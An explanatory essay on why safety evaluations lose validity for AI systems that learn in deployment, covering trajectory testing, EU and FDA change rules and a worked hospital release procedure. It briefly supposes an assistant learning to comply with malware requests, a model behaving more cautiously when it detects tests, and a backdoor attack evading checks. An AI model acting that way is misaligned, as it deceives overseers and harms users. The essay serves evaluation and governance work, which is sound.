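A test result applies to the weights a model had during the test. Suppose a hospital approves a network after checking it on 2,000 X-rays and then lets it run Tent. After the first batch, the network's scales and shifts differ from the ones the hospital checked. Its accuracy may be the same, but the hospital would have to test it again to know. In the stability tests described earlier, EATA without weight anchoring looked sound on the short stream and collapsed on the long one, so a tester who stopped early would have approved it.

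Testing again after every update is rarely practical. At ten images a second, a network that updates after every batch of 64 does so about 13,500 times a day. Retesting it each time on a fixed set of images takes only computing time, but safety evaluations of language models also need experts who try to provoke harmful answers. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that current evaluations cost too much to run continually.

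### Context, memory and weights

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of change after release. It describes systems that answer through a context window, the text a model can take into account at once. A session is the use of one window.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes account of an earlier message |
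| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory of its user |
| Parameter-based | The weights or other parameters | Across sessions | A model that trains on its users' corrections |

They write the system's state in session s after turn t as z, and the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | z, x)

In a frozen system the state z never changes, so every user who submits x gets answers from the same distribution. In the other systems z depends on earlier inputs, so a test covers only the states that occurred during it.

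By this definition, a system with fixed weights is not necessarily frozen. TDA leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged but stores features from earlier images in a cache, which is its z. MEMO changes the weights for each image and then resets them, so a tester can treat it as a fixed procedure if the test includes the update step.

The levels also differ in how easily a developer can undo a change. A developer can read a memory stored as text and delete a harmful entry, but can't do the same with a harmful lesson spread over millions of weights.

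### Testing where a system can go

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how a system's behavior develops, instead of measuring it once. They summarize the behavior as a profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests). The behavioral trajectory is the path of this profile over time. Evaluators would try to find out which profiles a system can reach and how often, and to forecast how a particular copy's profile will change.

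For the first goal, they would build a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of the system learn over long periods. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system's own choices. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off and run the usual tests. They could test an image classifier the same way, giving each copy a different order of weather conditions and a different mix of classes.

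A monitor for the second goal would then be trained on the records from the sandbox. It uses the current state and the expected inputs to predict what a later test would find. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one existing example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behavior changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

A sandbox can give only limited assurance. If 1,000 independent runs all end well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 300 failures among 100,000 users who each have their own copy. The calculation also assumes that the sandbox's inputs resemble the real ones.

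Two further obstacles come from the mathematics of systems that evolve over time. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of a model start out 0.1% different and the difference doubles with each session, it reaches about 100% after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely extends the forecast by only one session.

The second obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several lasting states, called attractors, depending on where it starts. In the earlier example with one adjustable shift, the network recovered from light fog but ended up labeling everything A in heavy fog. Testing it in a sandbox with only light fog would never reveal that failure. Testing can't rule out a bad attractor, however many runs go well, although a single bad run would prove that one exists.

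Pacchiardi and colleagues don't test how serious these obstacles are in practice. They recommend finding out by running such evaluations on current chatbots with memory, and designing updates that are easier to predict. For example, a system could stop learning at the end of the period the monitor can forecast, or return to an earlier state when the forecast becomes unreliable. RDumb's periodic reset is a crude version of this.

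### Why an approval may expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Some users then object to refusals and explain that they are security professionals, which is usually true. If 95 of 100 such users are honest, learning from user satisfaction teaches the assistant to comply with these requests, including those from the five who are lying. The pre-release report on its refusals is then out of date, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

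The assistant might also learn to recognize the style of formal tests and behave more cautiously during them. Testing more often could make this worse, because a model that learns from everything it processes also learns from the tests. Chan raises the same concern about overfitting to repeated evaluations.

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the risk depends on the kind of update. It is greatest if the model can drift arbitrarily far from the tested version and if people can't read what it has learned. Developers currently add safeguards and test the model after training it, and later learning removes the advantage of having these safety measures come last. An agent with months of memories would also be hard to test in advance, because testers would have to invent a realistic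 history for it.

Some of these arguments have experiments behind them, although the experiments test something simpler than learning in use.

| Claim | Experimental support | What rests on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training wears off | Short training runs on harmless data, or on a single request, can reduce refusals | That months of ordinary use do the same |
| Learning one thing changes others | Training on narrow bad behavior has caused bad behavior elsewhere | That everyday corrections have such side effects |
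| Undesirable values spread between copies | Chatbot personas have persuaded users to copy them into other chats | That values spread directly through shared memory |
| A model learns to behave differently in tests | None in the essay or the post | The whole argument |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for harm | None, only invented cases | The whole argument |

The evidence on safety training is the strongest. Antonelli and colleagues measured a loss of refusals, and Chan cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened safety. But these were deliberate training runs. A deployed system would learn from a mixture of data over a longer time, which could weaken safety more or, with continued safety training, less.

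### Responsibility after an incident

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) illustrates the legal problem with an insurance example. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it for months, unintentionally teaching it to discriminate against clients. The agent may lack the skill to notice the change, and the developer, who has that skill, no longer controls the model.

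If the operator has saved the weights before and after each update and logged the inputs, an investigator can run the same client's data through every version, find the first one that discriminates, and see what the model learned from in that update. These records establish when the behavior appeared, but a court would still have to decide who should have prevented it.

### The case for allowing updates

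A test result depends on both the model's weights and the conditions it is used in, so it can become outdated even if the model is frozen. The ResNet-50 that made about three times as many errors in thick fog had the same weights as before. A coding assistant trained in January has no training data on a software library released in March. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that deployed language model agents must adapt as their environment changes.

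An operator can also make updating safer by limiting the updates, for example by restricting them to normalization layers or by rejecting any version that differs too much from the tested one. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same series, suggests a version of this for language models. The updated model writes the answer until its word probabilities have diverged from the tested model's by a set amount, and the tested model then takes over.

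Another control is to make updates reversible. If the operator stores each update separately, as with LoRA's added matrices, removing them restores the tested weights exactly. This doesn't require cutting a single harmful pattern out of the weights, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay correctly points out nobody can do reliably. However, it also removes everything useful the model has learned since it was tested.

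Updating can even improve safety. When an operator notices a new kind of mistake, a model that can learn in use could be corrected within hours, whereas a frozen one keeps making it until the next release. This benefit depends on the correction not causing new mistakes elsewhere, which again needs testing.

### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets them. Three articles of the Act deal with later changes to the system.

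- Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.
- Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.
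- Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or to reduce the risk as far as possible.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the exemption, says the initial assessment must have covered these changes, so a provider can't qualify just by declaring that its system learns. Self-training creates the kind of feedback loop that Article 15(4) addresses, because the model's own answers become its labels.

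*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the research centre CERRE, finds the boundary between routine maintenance and substantial modification unclear. The project received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. If an employer retrains its recruitment software each year on the latest applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment allowed. A provider can choose a broad assessment to cover more future updates, but those updates must stay within the limits it set.

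CERRE also notes that general-purpose chatbots usually have no such assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare an updated version with. Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. In Wilf-Townsend's example, that rule fits the software company better than the insurance agent, who never decided to change anything.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

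### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also approves changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, their expected impact, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission.

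Such a plan would suit a manufacturer that wants to retrain a pneumonia detector every year on images from new scanners. Writing one for Tent is harder, because the manufacturer can specify which parameters may change but can't know in advance which weights will result. The manufacturer would have to set limits on the outcome in the plan, such as a minimum sensitivity, and show that the device enforces them.

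A manufacturer with a change control plan may still train and test each new version before releasing it, so having a plan doesn't mean that a device adapts on its own. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA described the machine-learning devices it had authorized up to then as typically "locked", meaning they did not change with use. That description is now old, but neither the 2025 guidance page nor CERRE's analysis identifies an authorized device that updates itself in use.

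The situation is similar for the most advanced language models. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, written after May 2026, still describes continual learning as largely absent from language models. Chatbots with memory save new information, but their weights change only when the developer releases a new version. Some specialized products come closer. Cursor updates its Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, several times a day.

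### A release procedure, step by step

A hospital could let its pneumonia detector adapt and still control which version makes the predictions.

1. The approved version classifies the patients' X-rays. A copy adapts to the same images in the background, and the hospital logs the images and the copy's weights.
2. Each week, the hospital stops the copy and runs it on a reference set of 2,000 labeled X-rays, 400 of them from patients with pneumonia.
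3. It rejects the copy if more than 3% of its answers differ from the approved version's, or if sensitivity or specificity falls by more than 2 points.
4. A copy that passes replaces the version in use, and the hospital keeps the approved weights.
5. Doctors confirm the diagnoses of 400 randomly chosen patients each week. If the version in use has missed too many cases of pneumonia, the hospital rolls back to the approved weights.

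Suppose the approved version finds 340 of the 400 cases in the reference set (85%) and clears 1,440 of the 1,600 healthy patients (90%). The adapted copy gives different answers on 50 X-rays, or 2.5%, which is within the limit. It misses 20 cases that the approved version found and finds 8 that the approved version missed. Among healthy patients, it removes 14 false alarms and adds 8. Overall accuracy barely changes, from 89.0% to 88.7%, but sensitivity falls from 85% to 82% (328 of 400). The hospital therefore rejects the copy, which would have passed a limit on overall accuracy.

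Each week's copy of the model has to be compared with the version the hospital approved, not with the previous week's copy. If every copy changed 2.5% of the previous one's answers, each would pass a week-to-week comparison, but after ten weeks up to a quarter of the answers could differ from the approved version's.

The rollback trigger needs a threshold too. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the weekly sample contains about 40 cases, and a detector with 85% sensitivity misses 6 of them on average. If the hospital rolls back after 10 misses in a week, chance alone would cause a rollback in about 7% of weeks. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the hospital would roll back in the first week about 80% of the time. Detecting smaller drops would require more confirmed diagnoses or a longer wait.

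### What the procedure would miss

The reference set tests the detector under the old conditions, but adaptation is meant to help under new ones. If none of the 2,000 X-rays comes from the hospital's new scanner, a copy that fails on that scanner can still pass. The test can also reject a useful adaptation. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, adapting a ResNet-50 to heavy corruption lowered its accuracy on clean photographs by more than 4 points, so a 2-point limit would have rejected a network that was much better on the images it was adapting to. The hospital therefore has to add labeled images from each new scanner, which is the labeling work that adaptation was supposed to avoid.

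Weekly releases are also too slow for some uses. A car that enters fog needs the correction within minutes, so its model would have to update while the car is being driven. The developer could test short windows of adaptation in advance, as described for RDumb, and rely on resets. Approval would then cover the update procedure and its limits, because no one would check the weights that each update produces.

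A malicious change could pass every step. Nguyen and Nguyen's targeted attack is designed to affect only images with a certain mark, so testing on a reference set without marked images would not detect it, and the weekly sample would probably contain too few to reveal it.

Repeated testing weakens the test as well. If every weekly copy had the same serious flaw and the test caught it 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of the year's 52 copies would pass is 93%. If the developers also adjust the method whenever a copy fails, they gradually tune it to those 2,000 X-rays. Regularly replacing part of the set and keeping another part for rare use would reduce this problem.

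Finally, the procedure tests one system at a time. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. The first system's developer recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan approved in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the second system was validated with the old risk scores, so its alarms may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. Testing each system separately could miss this, so the hospital would also need to run test patients through both systems in sequence.
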